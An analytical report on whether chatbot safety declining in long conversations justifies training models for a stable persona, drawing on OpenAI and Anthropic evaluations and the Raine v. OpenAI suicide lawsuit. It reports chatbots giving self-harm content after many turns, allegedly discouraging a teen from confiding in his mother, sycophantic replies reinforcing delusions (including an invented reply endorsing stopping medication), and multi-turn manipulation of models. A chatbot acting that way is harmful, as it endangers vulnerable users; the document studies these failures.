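# Safety loss in long chatbot conversations as a reason to train models for a stable persona

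## Long conversations, the assistant persona and the argument that links them

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts what text comes next, that has been further trained to converse with people. People use chatbots for code and recipes, and also for advice and company when they are in distress. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its protections work better in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. Families have sued over deaths and breakdowns that followed extended use. Some researchers trace such failures to the model slipping out of the helpful character that its training gave it, and they want developers to train models to stay in that character. It is hard to tell whether this would fix the weakness that hurt people, partly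 because "long", "drift" and "safety" each cover several different things.

### How a chat model writes a reply

Each time the user sends a message, the software gives the chat model the whole conversation so far, including the new message. The model writes a reply, which becomes part of the next input, according to *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The model keeps no separate impression of the user between messages. Each user message or model reply is called a turn, and all of this text together is the model's context. The context usually opens with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the developer places before the first message.

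At turn 80, the model reads 79 earlier turns, about half of which it wrote. In a post on protecting users' wellbeing, Anthropic explained that a model reads earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it, which makes it harder to change direction. This matters for safety because a slightly bad answer at turn 30 stays in the context, where it can make a worse one at turn 32 more likely.

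The context also has a limit. Recent Claude models accept up to a million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), enough for several novels, but accuracy and recall fall as the context fills. When space runs out, a chat interface may drop the oldest messages, or the system may replace the early part of the conversation with a summary. Either way, something the user said early on can be missing when it becomes relevant hours later.

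### Where the assistant persona comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the steps that turn a text predictor into an assistant. In pre-training, the model learns to continue documents of every kind. To continue a forum argument or a scene in a novel well, it has to model the people speaking, and the paper calls these simulated characters personas. The developer then formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and has the model write the Assistant's lines. Early assistants needed little more than this. For example, one prompt from 2021 consisted of fourteen sample conversations in which the Assistant behaved helpfully.

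Post-training, the phase after pre-training, then adjusts the model to improve those lines. Developers show it selected conversations, reward the kinds of replies human raters prefer, and in some cases train it to follow a written statement of principles. The result is the assistant persona, the helpful, harmless character that the model plays by default. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete this account is. This doubt matters because a model may also fail for reasons unrelated to the character it is playing.

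Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and respond well to people at risk. OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with supportive language, and that it trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to professional help. Safety training does not guarantee that a model will keep its assistant persona afterwards. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction in models' internal activity that tracks how close they are to the assistant persona, and concluded that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to that persona.

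### Layers of protection

The replies a chatbot user sees depend on more than the trained model. A safeguard is anything meant to keep those replies safe, and safeguards come in layers that can fail separately.

The trained behaviour just described is one layer of protection. OpenAI gives an example of how it can fail, in which ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent but, after many messages, offers an answer that goes against its safeguards. A second layer consists of filters outside the model, usually classifiers, which are separate programs that scan a conversation and flag or block parts of it. OpenAI reports that content got through because a classifier underestimated its severity. A third layer consists of product features, such as ChatGPT's reminders to take a break during very long sessions, or the banner with crisis resources that appears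 on Claude's website when a classifier detects signs of suicidal thinking. A break reminder can appear on schedule and still fail to protect a user who dismisses it.

The developer writes the system prompt for the product, but it works only as far as the model follows it. Its effect can be large. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the bare model behaved appropriately from start to finish in 84% of simulated conversations on child safety, and in 100% when given the website's system prompt. Both figures exclude the further safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A test of a bare model is therefore a poor guide to what a user of the finished product would have seen. Likewise, a terrible transcript from a real product does not show by itself which layer failed.

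### Why so much testing has been short

Single exchanges are easy to test because testers can give every model the same list of prompts and have a judge grade the one reply to each. Conversations are harder to test because the user's next message depends on the model's last reply. A second language model, called a simulated user, now usually plays the user. At Anthropic, policy experts describe the user's persona, aims and tactics, an older Claude model writes the user's messages to fit that description, and the tested model is graded on whether it behaved appropriately throughout.

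*The Slow Drift of Support* (2026), a study of mental-health dialogues, notes that most safety evaluations and datasets use single turns or short conversations. The largest published benchmark for mental-health safety contains only one-turn dialogues in English, according to *EMPATH* (2026), which introduces a multilingual alternative. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that multi-turn tests commonly run for three to ten turns. *K-Bench* (2026) points out that isolated prompts give little chance to test gradual disclosure, changing severity or sustained follow-up, and that people in trouble seldom announce a crisis in their first message. It describes one longer test, which uses 90 simulated conversations of 20 turns each but covers only suicide risk and models from three providers.

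Some safety training has had the same bias toward single exchanges. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, compared methods that train on single exchanges with a method that trains on multi-turn conversations. Models from the single-exchange methods looked very safe in single-turn tests but lost over 40% of their safety in multi-turn tests, while models from the multi-turn method stayed safe in both. If that result applies to chatbots in general, it suggests that developers could remedy the loss by including long conversations in safety training, without any theory of personas.

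### Three things called "long"

In the narrowest sense, a long conversation is a single chat with many turns. The context fills with text, much of it written by the model, and this accumulated text may affect the model's replies.

Use across many chats is different because each new chat begins with a nearly empty context, without the earlier replies that led the model astray. Stored memory complicates this. According to OpenAI's *memory and new controls for ChatGPT*, from April 2025 ChatGPT could draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as on a list of saved facts. A background process, which OpenAI calls "dreaming", condenses many conversations into a memory state, a digest of the user that feeds into new chats. OpenAI treats safety across chats as a separate research problem, with the aim that someone who expresses suicidal intent in one chat should still get a suitable response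 in a later one.

Months of reliance on a chatbot are a fact about the person more than about any conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* mentions a lawsuit over an adolescent who reportedly formed a months-long attachment to a chatbot from Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, and later died by suicide. *The Slow Drift of Support* locates the danger in dependence that forms gradually through continued empathy and comfort, without any single obvious violation. This could happen over six months of ten-message chats, even if the model kept its assistant persona in every one. By contrast, a programmer can exchange three hundred turns with a chatbot in an afternoon and then not think about it for days. A test of a single fifty-turn chat is relevant to the programmer's situation but provides very little evidence about reliance that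 forms over months.

### Persona drift, thematic drift and attractor states

An invented conversation shows how these terms differ. Dana asks a chatbot for help with a household budget. By the tenth turn the spreadsheet works, and the chatbot adds, unasked, that a ledger is a kind of memory, and asks what it means to remember. Dana plays along, and they discuss whether machines have an inner life. The chatbot stays courteous, says what it does not know, and offers to return to the budget. Ten turns later, Dana writes that she has stopped taking her medication because she has never felt so clear-headed. The chatbot replies, "Then you don't need it. The others can't see you the way I do."

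The shift from rent to memory is thematic drift, a movement towards subjects that nobody asked for. It did Dana no harm, and the chatbot still behaved recognisably as an assistant. The reply about the tablets is persona drift, a movement away from the assistant persona. A chatbot still in that persona would have expressed concern and suggested that Dana call her doctor. Because the dangerous reply stays on Dana's subject, a check for stray themes could miss it while flagging the harmless shift to memory.

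Researchers can count themes in real chats if they define them precisely enough. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) codes chatbot messages for metaphysical themes such as awakening, consciousness or resonance, and excludes ordinary uses of such words, including "recursion" in programming. For conversations between two models, *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge that sorts dialogues into six phases. The first is task-focused talk, and the second is marked by phrases such as "I find myself wondering".

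An attractor state is a pattern across many conversations, so Dana's conversation alone cannot show one. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe attractors as stable sets of behaviours that conversations settle into whatever the topic. If a hundred conversations began with budgets, tomato plants and football, and most ended on the inner life of machines, that would be an attractor. The best-known example is the "spiritual bliss" that Anthropic reported in 2025 in conversations between copies of its Claude Opus 4. Attractors can also be tedious and quite assistant-like. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two copies of OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 keep turning to frameworks and procedures. When started on rock climbing, they end up repeating to each other that gym grades are local.

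"Persona drift" has a second use. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) applies it to models that diverge from a role they were assigned. Such a model may drift back towards its default manner, which is the assistant persona. These studies therefore show that models drift out of assigned roles, but not necessarily that they drift out of the assistant persona. *ContextEcho* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It tested 23 models on transcripts of long coding sessions and found substantial drift from the assistant persona in some of them. Summarising the earlier context did not reliably reset it.

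### The argument

The case for persona-stability training, meaning training intended to keep a model in its assistant persona however a conversation develops, runs as follows:

1. A chatbot's replies become less safe as a conversation grows longer.
2. The cause is drift away from the assistant persona.
3. Training against drift, including drift into recurring themes, keeps the model in that persona.
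4. Therefore such training protects vulnerable users.

OpenAI's statement is the most prominent source for the argument's first premise. Much of the support for the next two comes from Lu and colleagues, who link harmful replies to persona drift and call for training and steering that anchor models more deeply. The argument also includes recurring themes because of a suspicion that persona drift and attractors are related, which Ko and Geiping trace to a 2025 essay. On this view, the assistant is an underspecified character, and without a human partner the model falls back on whatever mode its training reinforced most.

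To show that safety falls as conversations get longer, a study has to track the safe-response rate, the share of replies that a judge rates safe, turn by turn. It also has to hold the difficulty of the requests steady. People tend to disclose worse things later, so a model could fail more often at turn 40 because the requests are harder by then. What the user says also affects safety a good deal, regardless of the conversation's length. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 chatbots. Without a system prompt about teenage users, most of the chatbots failed 10 to 12 percentage points more often on diagnosis, medication and substance misuse when the teenager pushed back on an answer. The cleanest design would put the same request early in one conversation and late in another, after a long stretch of harmless talk. Records of real conversations would then have to show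 the same decline.

The causal premise requires evidence that drift comes before the unsafe reply, and that restoring the model's persona without changing the conversation's length restores safety. A correlation between drift and harm isn't enough, because there are other possible explanations. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, split clinical questions across several turns and found that 17 models became worse at holding to correct answers, or to a decision not to answer, when given wrong suggestions. The average loss reached up to 30%. This result can be explained without a change in persona. The opening instructions may also lose influence as the conversation grows, or the cause may be sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

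Testing the premise about training would require comparing the same model with and without the training, in long conversations of kinds that the training did not include. The measure of persona would have to do more than count forbidden themes. The trial would also have to test training rather than another method. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13*, on character training, distinguishes prompting a model, steering its internal activity while it runs, and changing the model itself by training, in order of increasing effect and effort. Success at steering shows that holding the persona can help, but not whether training can hold it.

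The conclusion requires more than the three premises, because all three could be true and users could still come to harm. Lu and colleagues distinguish building a good persona from stabilising it. A model that flatters people from the first turn and never drifts is stable, but still dangerous to someone losing touch with reality. The argument also requires that the harm arose over many turns in one chat, because training that keeps a persona stable through turn 200 has no obvious effect on a dependence that grew over months of short chats.

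## What developers have admitted and measured

### OpenAI's statement of August 2025

The best-known admission about long chats came from OpenAI on 26 August 2025, as a California couple sued the company over the death of their son. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". It gave the example of a chatbot that first offers a hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer that goes against the safeguards. A spokesperson repeated the admission to the press the next day, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines* (2025).

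OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time", which suggests internal evidence, but it published none with the statement. It gave no failure rate, no number of turns after which the decline begins, and no cause. The word "degrade" describes only a result. The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, stay the same throughout a chat, and only the text it reads changes. The statement fits equally well with a model that slips out of its assistant persona, one that copies its own earlier mistakes, or one that overlooks something the user wrote two hundred messages ago.

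OpenAI also described a failure that could happen even in the first reply. Someone who hasn't slept for two nights enthusiastically tells ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The model may miss the danger, take the remark as playful, and explore it with curiosity, a trait developers usually want in an assistant. Doing so can reinforce the belief.

### Sending distressed users to another model

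OpenAI's first remedy was to change which model answers. A week after the admission, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they reply. In its tests, these models had applied safety guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better. A router, a program that chooses a model based on the conversation so far, would switch to a reasoning model when it detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had picked.

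A month later, on 3 October, OpenAI's router began sending sensitive conversations from the non-reasoning models to GPT-5 Instant, the default model, instead of the slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a retrained version of GPT-5 Instant now did just as well as the reasoning model on such questions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published in November, reports scores that are less even than "just as well" suggests. Each score is the share of difficult test conversations in which the model's reply broke no policy. On mental health (delusions, psychosis and mania), the reasoning model scored 0.466 and the October version of GPT-5 Instant scored 0.944. On self-harm intent, the reasoning model did better, scoring 0.959 to GPT-5 Instant's 0.893. If these scores are a fair guide, OpenAI spent some weeks sending people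 in acute distress to a model that failed more than half of the hard mental-health cases. The reasoning model was still the better choice at the time, because the August version of GPT-5 Instant failed three-quarters of them.

Routing replaces the model but keeps the context. The new model is given everything the old one wrote, including any replies that made matters worse, and has to start responding differently in the middle of the conversation.

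### How OpenAI built its October tests

OpenAI published the first substantial set of numbers on 27 October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The company had retrained GPT-5 Instant with help from more than 170 clinicians. It then compared the new version with the August one on three sets of more than a thousand difficult conversations each. An automated grader judged whether replies met OpenAI's own standards. Compliance rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, from 27% to 92% on psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance, meaning an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

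OpenAI also assembled a set of long conversations from real-world scenarios, chosen because models were likely to fail on them, and estimated that its latest models "maintained over 95% reliability". The accompanying chart covers requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and OpenAI's caption describes the October model as safer, with safety that "holds up better over long conversations". This implies the older model's safety held up worse, which supports the August admission. But OpenAI's text doesn't include a rate for the older model or the number of turns, and withholding instructions is only part of responding well to someone in danger.

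OpenAI built the tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Choosing cases this way also exaggerates improvement, so the large gains on the other sets need some discounting. Suppose two equally good models each fail one conversation in ten, at random. If a tester runs both on the conversations that the first model failed, the first scores 0% and the second about 90%. This effect probably explains some of the jump from 27% to 92%. It is unlikely to explain most of it, because being newer was not enough for a model to pass. GPT-5.1 Thinking, a later model, scored only 0.684 on the mental-health test in November.

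OpenAI writes detailed guides to ideal and undesired replies, and uses them both to train the model and to track its performance. A high score therefore shows that the model has learned the guides, but not whether the guides are right.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test did. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesired ones on mental health than GPT-4o, an older model, and 52% fewer on self-harm. In August, OpenAI had reported that the previous version of GPT-5 reduced undesired replies in mental-health emergencies by more than 25% compared with GPT-4o. The 39% and 25% figures may not be comparable, because the test sets probably differ. If they were, the October update would account for a further reduction of at most about a fifth, while in the automated test it was almost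 nine-tenths. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI estimated that non-compliant replies in live use fell by 65% to 80%, but it did not separate long chats from short ones. It also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so a failure rate of even a few per cent would matter.

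In the November addendum, OpenAI describes its standard test conversations as typically very long and says it seeds them with undesired replies from past models. The test sets that produced the 27% and 50% results were therefore probably already tests of long conversations that had gone wrong. That makes the August model's 27% the closest thing to a public measure of how ChatGPT behaved late in a derailed chat when OpenAI made its admission. But the figure does not isolate the effect of length, because OpenAI did not report how the same model handled the same requests at the start of a chat.

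### Tests with a simulated user

A fixed transcript leaves the tested model only the last reply to write, so the model never gets the chance to steer the conversation away from trouble. In March 2026, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the company introduced tests in which a simulated user responds to what the model actually writes and tries to draw out a bad reply. The grader checks every reply, whereas the older tests checked only the last, and the score is the share of replies that break no policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, give these scores for self-harm:

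| Model | May 2026 card | August 2026 card |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.842 | – |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.976 | – |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.924 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.913 | 0.839 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | – | 0.852 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | – | 0.967 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0.901 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 0.911 |

The two models that appear in both cards scored 7 to 11 points lower in August than in May. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time and that it retests the latest version of each older model, so only scores within one column are comparable. Its 2025 figures have the same problem. The August 2025 model's score for emotional reliance was 0.507 in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and 0.688 in the card that followed two weeks later. The addendum also splits self-harm into two tests, whose scores rose from 0.874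 to 0.933 and from 0.805 to 0.890. Neither pair matches the 77% and 91% that OpenAI announced the same day.

Even within a column, newer models sometimes scored lower than older ones. GPT-5.3 Instant scored below GPT-5.2 Instant, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the June update of the model it replaced, a drop that OpenAI found statistically significant. OpenAI saw no increase in bad replies when it tested the new model with live users, and said that it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

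A score of 0.901 per reply can also sound safer than it is. If failures were independent, a twenty-reply conversation would have only a 12% chance of containing no violation, or 51% at a score of 0.967. Real failures almost certainly cluster in a few bad conversations, which would make clean conversations more common than that, but the cards do not give the share of clean conversations or break the scores down by turn. A model that fails evenly throughout could get the same score as one that makes no errors for thirty turns and then fails repeatedly, but only the second would show the decline that OpenAI described in August 2025.

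The blogger thezvi objected in *GPT 5.5* that these tests check only whether a reply broke policy, when what matters is whether it helped or harmed the user. A chatbot that answered every message with a hotline number would probably score close to 1. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks testers to count overrefusal, or needlessly withholding help, as a failure alongside harm.

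### The gains of May 2026

In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026), OpenAI gave a different account of what goes wrong in long conversations. A request can look ordinary by itself but mean something else in light of earlier messages. To take an invented example, asking for help finding a dog a new home is usually no cause for concern, but it is a warning sign if the same person wrote forty turns earlier that they would not be around by Friday. OpenAI updated its policies and training so that ChatGPT would connect such messages. The company reported that in tests with long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases where the danger was to other people.

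OpenAI did not publish the rates behind these percentages, so readers can only put bounds on them. If the safe-response rate for self-harm rose by half its earlier value, it cannot have started above 67%, because it cannot end above 100%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the rate cannot have started above 50%. Rises from 20% to 30% and from 60% to 90% both fit the first reading, but they would leave the chatbot at very different levels of safety. The rate could have started close to 95% only if OpenAI meant that unsafe replies fell by half, which its wording does not suggest.

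Less than seven months after reporting over 95% reliability, OpenAI had a set of long self-harm conversations on which its models had probably been failing at least a third of the time. Both results can be true, because the October chart covered requests for instructions and the May cases involved requests that looked innocent. But the 95% figure can't be used to estimate how safe ChatGPT was in long conversations generally.

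Persona drift also doesn't explain the failure that OpenAI described in May very well. A chatbot that cheerfully helps to rehome the dog is behaving like an assistant. Noticing the earlier message would have taken attentiveness, which is part of a persona only if the term covers anything a good model does. It is not obvious that training a model to stay in character would make it more attentive.

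OpenAI's other change addressed signs of danger spread across separate chats. A model trained for safety reasoning now writes short factual notes about these signs, called safety summaries, and ChatGPT can consult them in a later conversation. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses across conversations improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. By the same arithmetic, the earlier rates were at most 72% and 66%. A model has little time to drift in a new chat, so the earlier unsafe responses seem to have come from missing information rather than a change of character.

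In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note about suicidal intent could affect later chats until it expires. The work covers suicide, self-harm and violence towards others, but not delusions or emotional reliance, where harm may build up without any moment of acute danger.

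OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI ran them with and without "safety context", a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and reported significant gains with it on every set of tests. It also reported improvement on tests of whether the model refuses harmless requests.

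In the Astra card, OpenAI credits new robustness training with making the model harder to manipulate, including over longer exchanges. Its multi-turn test used automated attackers that OpenAI had kept out of training and that could adjust their strategy after each answer. Astra resisted them better than earlier models did. This result concerns attempts to break the model's rules rather than conversations with people in distress. If the result holds up, developers can improve safety over many turns by training against adversaries, without a theory of persona.

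### Anthropic's results

Anthropic has tested its models on single messages about suicide and self-harm, on whole simulated conversations, and on real conversations that were already under way. The table shows how often each model responded appropriately, according to Anthropic, and its single-message figures cover only messages with clear risk.

| Model | Single messages | Multi-turn conversations | Continuing older real conversations |
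|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

The models score about the same on single messages but very differently in conversations, so a test of single messages alone would have made Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successors. Its fall from 97% to 56% can't be attributed to length alone, because the tests differ in other ways. In the multi-turn test, Anthropic also checks whether the model asks clarifying questions and whether it offers resources without being overbearing, and the scenarios vary in severity. Opus 4.5 even scored higher on the real conversations, which Anthropic considers the harder test, than on the simulated ones.

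The real conversations are the most useful of these tests for studying drift. Users had shared them through a feedback button, and the replies came from older Claude models, which sometimes handled the conversations badly. Anthropic asked newer models to continue each transcript as if they had written the earlier replies themselves, a technique called prefilling. OpenAI's seeded tests work similarly. On the same transcripts, Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 36% of the time and Opus 4.5 91%. A bad history evidently influences a model's next reply but does not determine it, and some difference between the two models had a large effect, though Anthropic does not isolate which one. It attributes the multi-turn scores partly to newer models' skill at acknowledging users' beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them.

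The same technique gave much worse results on sycophancy. Opus 4.5 corrected course in 10% of conversations, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 37%. This time Anthropic had not selected conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction. It still saw significant room for improvement, and attributed the results to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had emphasised pushback when training Haiku 4.5, which testers sometimes found excessive, and it reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5. If that explanation is right, part of the problem lies in the character Anthropic chose, and keeping that character stable would preserve that part of the problem.

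Anthropic ran these self-harm tests without its website's system prompt, so they may understate how Claude behaves in the finished product.

### What developers say about the cause

These figures come from two companies, so they don't show how Google's Gemini or Character.AI's companion chatbots perform. In *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) report that developers have no common approach to several issues, including how to handle crises over many turns. They also report that each laboratory works largely in isolation, and that legal concerns and competition limit what companies share. This may help explain why OpenAI publishes percentage gains without starting rates.

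In these statements and test reports, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic attributes the decline to persona. In 2025, OpenAI wrote about safety training degrading, but by 2026 it wrote mostly about models failing to connect warning signs. In April 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only from a pattern within a long conversation or across several. In August 2026, the research group Transluce published a study of chatbots and suicide risk. According to Axios' *Study* (2026), OpenAI welcomed "encouraging progress" and Anthropic pointed to expert-informed training and classifiers, but neither gave a cause in its quoted reply.

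Anthropic comes closest to describing a mechanism when it says that a model treats earlier dialogue as its own and tries to stay consistent with it. The persona explanation comes from research papers, such as one by Lu and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic. Both accounts could describe the same event, since a model that reads forty of its own flattering replies might continue in the persona of a flatterer. It might also only repeat the pattern of the text, and the two possibilities cannot be distinguished by scoring its replies.

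## Court cases over harm after extended use

Lawsuits contain the most detailed public accounts of what people and chatbots wrote to each other before a death or a breakdown. But lawyers assemble those accounts to win, and an allegation deserves less weight than a company's admission or a court's finding. Almost everything known about the chatbots' role in the harm is still allegation. In four of the most discussed cases (Raine, Garcia, Brooks and Soelberg), no court has found that a chatbot caused the harm.

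### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 26 August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died. Their 39-page complaint draws heavily on Adam's chat logs, according to *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025).

The parents allege that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. By late autumn he was writing to it about loneliness and loss, and in December he told it that he sometimes thought about suicide. They allege that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January 2025, that he told it about several attempts in March, and that it discouraged him from confiding in his mother. He died on 11 April 2025, about seven months after he started using the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o.

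The *First Amended Complaint*, which the parents' lawyers at Edelson PC filed in October 2025, gives counts that it attributes to OpenAI's own monitoring. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April. By March, Adam was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT.

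These numbers show heavy and growing use, but they are weak evidence that ChatGPT's replies got worse. The lawyers also allege that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, while messages with self-harm language rose tenfold. By those figures, his daily chats also rose roughly tenfold, so the share of messages about self-harm may have barely changed. The figure of 1,275 is hard to interpret too, because every referral to a suicide hotline adds to it and chatbots usually write more than their users do.

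"Chats" here almost certainly means messages, because 300 separate conversations in four hours would leave 48 seconds for each. Those messages could have come from one very long conversation or thirty short ones. Raine clearly involved repeated use over months that became reliance. It probably also involved long single conversations, but the counts do not show how long they were or how many of the worst replies came late in a conversation.

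The complaint describes an exchange in March in which ChatGPT at first resisted a dangerous question from Adam and offered crisis resources. In his next message, Adam gave a harmless-sounding reason for asking, of a kind ChatGPT had just suggested, and ChatGPT answered. The months of earlier conversation may have made the model more compliant, but the same two messages might have produced the same result in a new chat.

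If the flag counts are right, OpenAI's classifiers detected signs of danger hundreds of times and the conversations continued. The parents also allege, according to Hendrix, that the classifier gave the last photograph Adam uploaded a self-harm risk score of 0%. Training the model to keep its persona would not fix a filter that misses an image or a company that takes no effective action on the messages its filter catches, because both failures are outside the model.

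### Changed rules or a degrading model

In the amended complaint, the parents offer an alternative to the degradation account. They allege that ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules, and that OpenAI had relaxed those rules to keep people talking. According to TIME, OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines called for a refusal when a user raised self-harm. Under the May 2024 guidelines, the assistant was not to "change or quit the conversation", but it also was not to encourage or enable self-harm. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the family, told TIME that these instructions contradict each other. The parents allege that OpenAI weakened the rules again in February 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Relaxed Self-Harm Safeguards Before Suicide, Suit Says* (2025) identifies the document as the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave.

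The wording of the rules is a matter of record. OpenAI's motive, and any effect on Adam, are allegations. Setting the two sequences side by side helps to test the claim:

| Date | OpenAI's rules | Adam Raine's use, as alleged |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse when a user raises self-harm | – |
| May 2024 | Stay in the conversation, but do not encourage or enable self-harm | – |
| September 2024 | – | Starts using ChatGPT for schoolwork |
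| December 2024 | – | First mentions suicide |
| January 2025 | – | ChatGPT discusses methods; a few dozen messages a day |
| February 2025 | Self-harm leaves the list of disallowed content; "take extra care in risky situations" | – |
| March 2025 | – | Reports attempts; nearly four hours a day |
| April 2025 | – | More than 300 messages a day; dies on 11 April |

The February revision can't explain what ChatGPT allegedly wrote in January. It could have made matters worse afterwards. The lawyers stress that Adam's use soared after the revision, but that could have happened for many other reasons.

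The May 2024 rule is a better candidate because it was in place before Adam sent his first message. If it was the cause, ChatGPT should have responded badly from his first disclosure onwards, in short chats as much as in long ones. Degradation would instead produce better replies early in each chat, worse ones later, and a recovery whenever he opened a new chat. The complaint gives the day and sometimes the minute of its quotations, but not their turn numbers, so a reader cannot check for that pattern.

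Some of the quoted replies do fit a failure from the start. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT answered Adam's first mention of suicide with sympathy and a remark that many anxious people find such thoughts comforting, and did not urge him to get help. But the quoted reply opens with "First" and makes no second point, which suggests that more text followed. If the missing text referred him to a professional, the exchange would be weaker evidence of a failure from the start.

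A new rule also has no effect until training or instructions change the model, so GPT-4o may not have begun to behave differently on the date of the document. OpenAI says it began training its models to give supportive replies in early 2023, so the move away from flat refusal may have begun more than a year before the May 2024 rule. And a flat refusal is not obviously safer for someone in crisis, who may read it as another rejection.

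Despite these gaps, the policy account is a serious problem for the argument from persona. OpenAI's rules described staying in the conversation and making the user feel heard as part of ChatGPT's character. If those instructions produced the harmful replies, ChatGPT could write them without leaving its assistant persona, and training that made the persona more stable would have preserved the fault.

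The parents' lawyers have a reason to prefer this account whether or not it is right, because a deliberate choice is a graver accusation than an unforeseen weakness. That may be why their filings make less of OpenAI's August 2025 admission about long interactions than one would expect. They could not cite it in the original complaint, because OpenAI published it only after news of the suit. Instead, they used the GPT-5 system card to argue that OpenAI had tested safety almost entirely on one-off prompts, while designing GPT-4o for long exchanges. By October they could have built their case on the admission, but in the opening of the amended complaint they insist that the death was "not a glitch" and blame design choices and the changed rules.

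The later suits seem similar to the earlier ones. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) summarise eight state suits against OpenAI in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The OpenAI admissions they mention concern autonomous agents rather than long chats.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI responded in court on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy and denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company argued that the full chat history supports its denial, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts and other risk factors going back several years before he used it. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that OpenAI also blamed his misuse of the platform. *OpenAI Disputes Liability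 in Teen Suicide Case*, from the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that the company invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that others provide, and filed the full transcripts under seal.

The two sides disagree less about what Adam and ChatGPT wrote than about its consequences. The complaint itself quotes Adam saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. It also describes ChatGPT offering crisis resources and suggesting he reach out to someone, then continuing the conversation. Fortune (2025) had already reported in August that the chatbot sometimes gave such resources but often did not.

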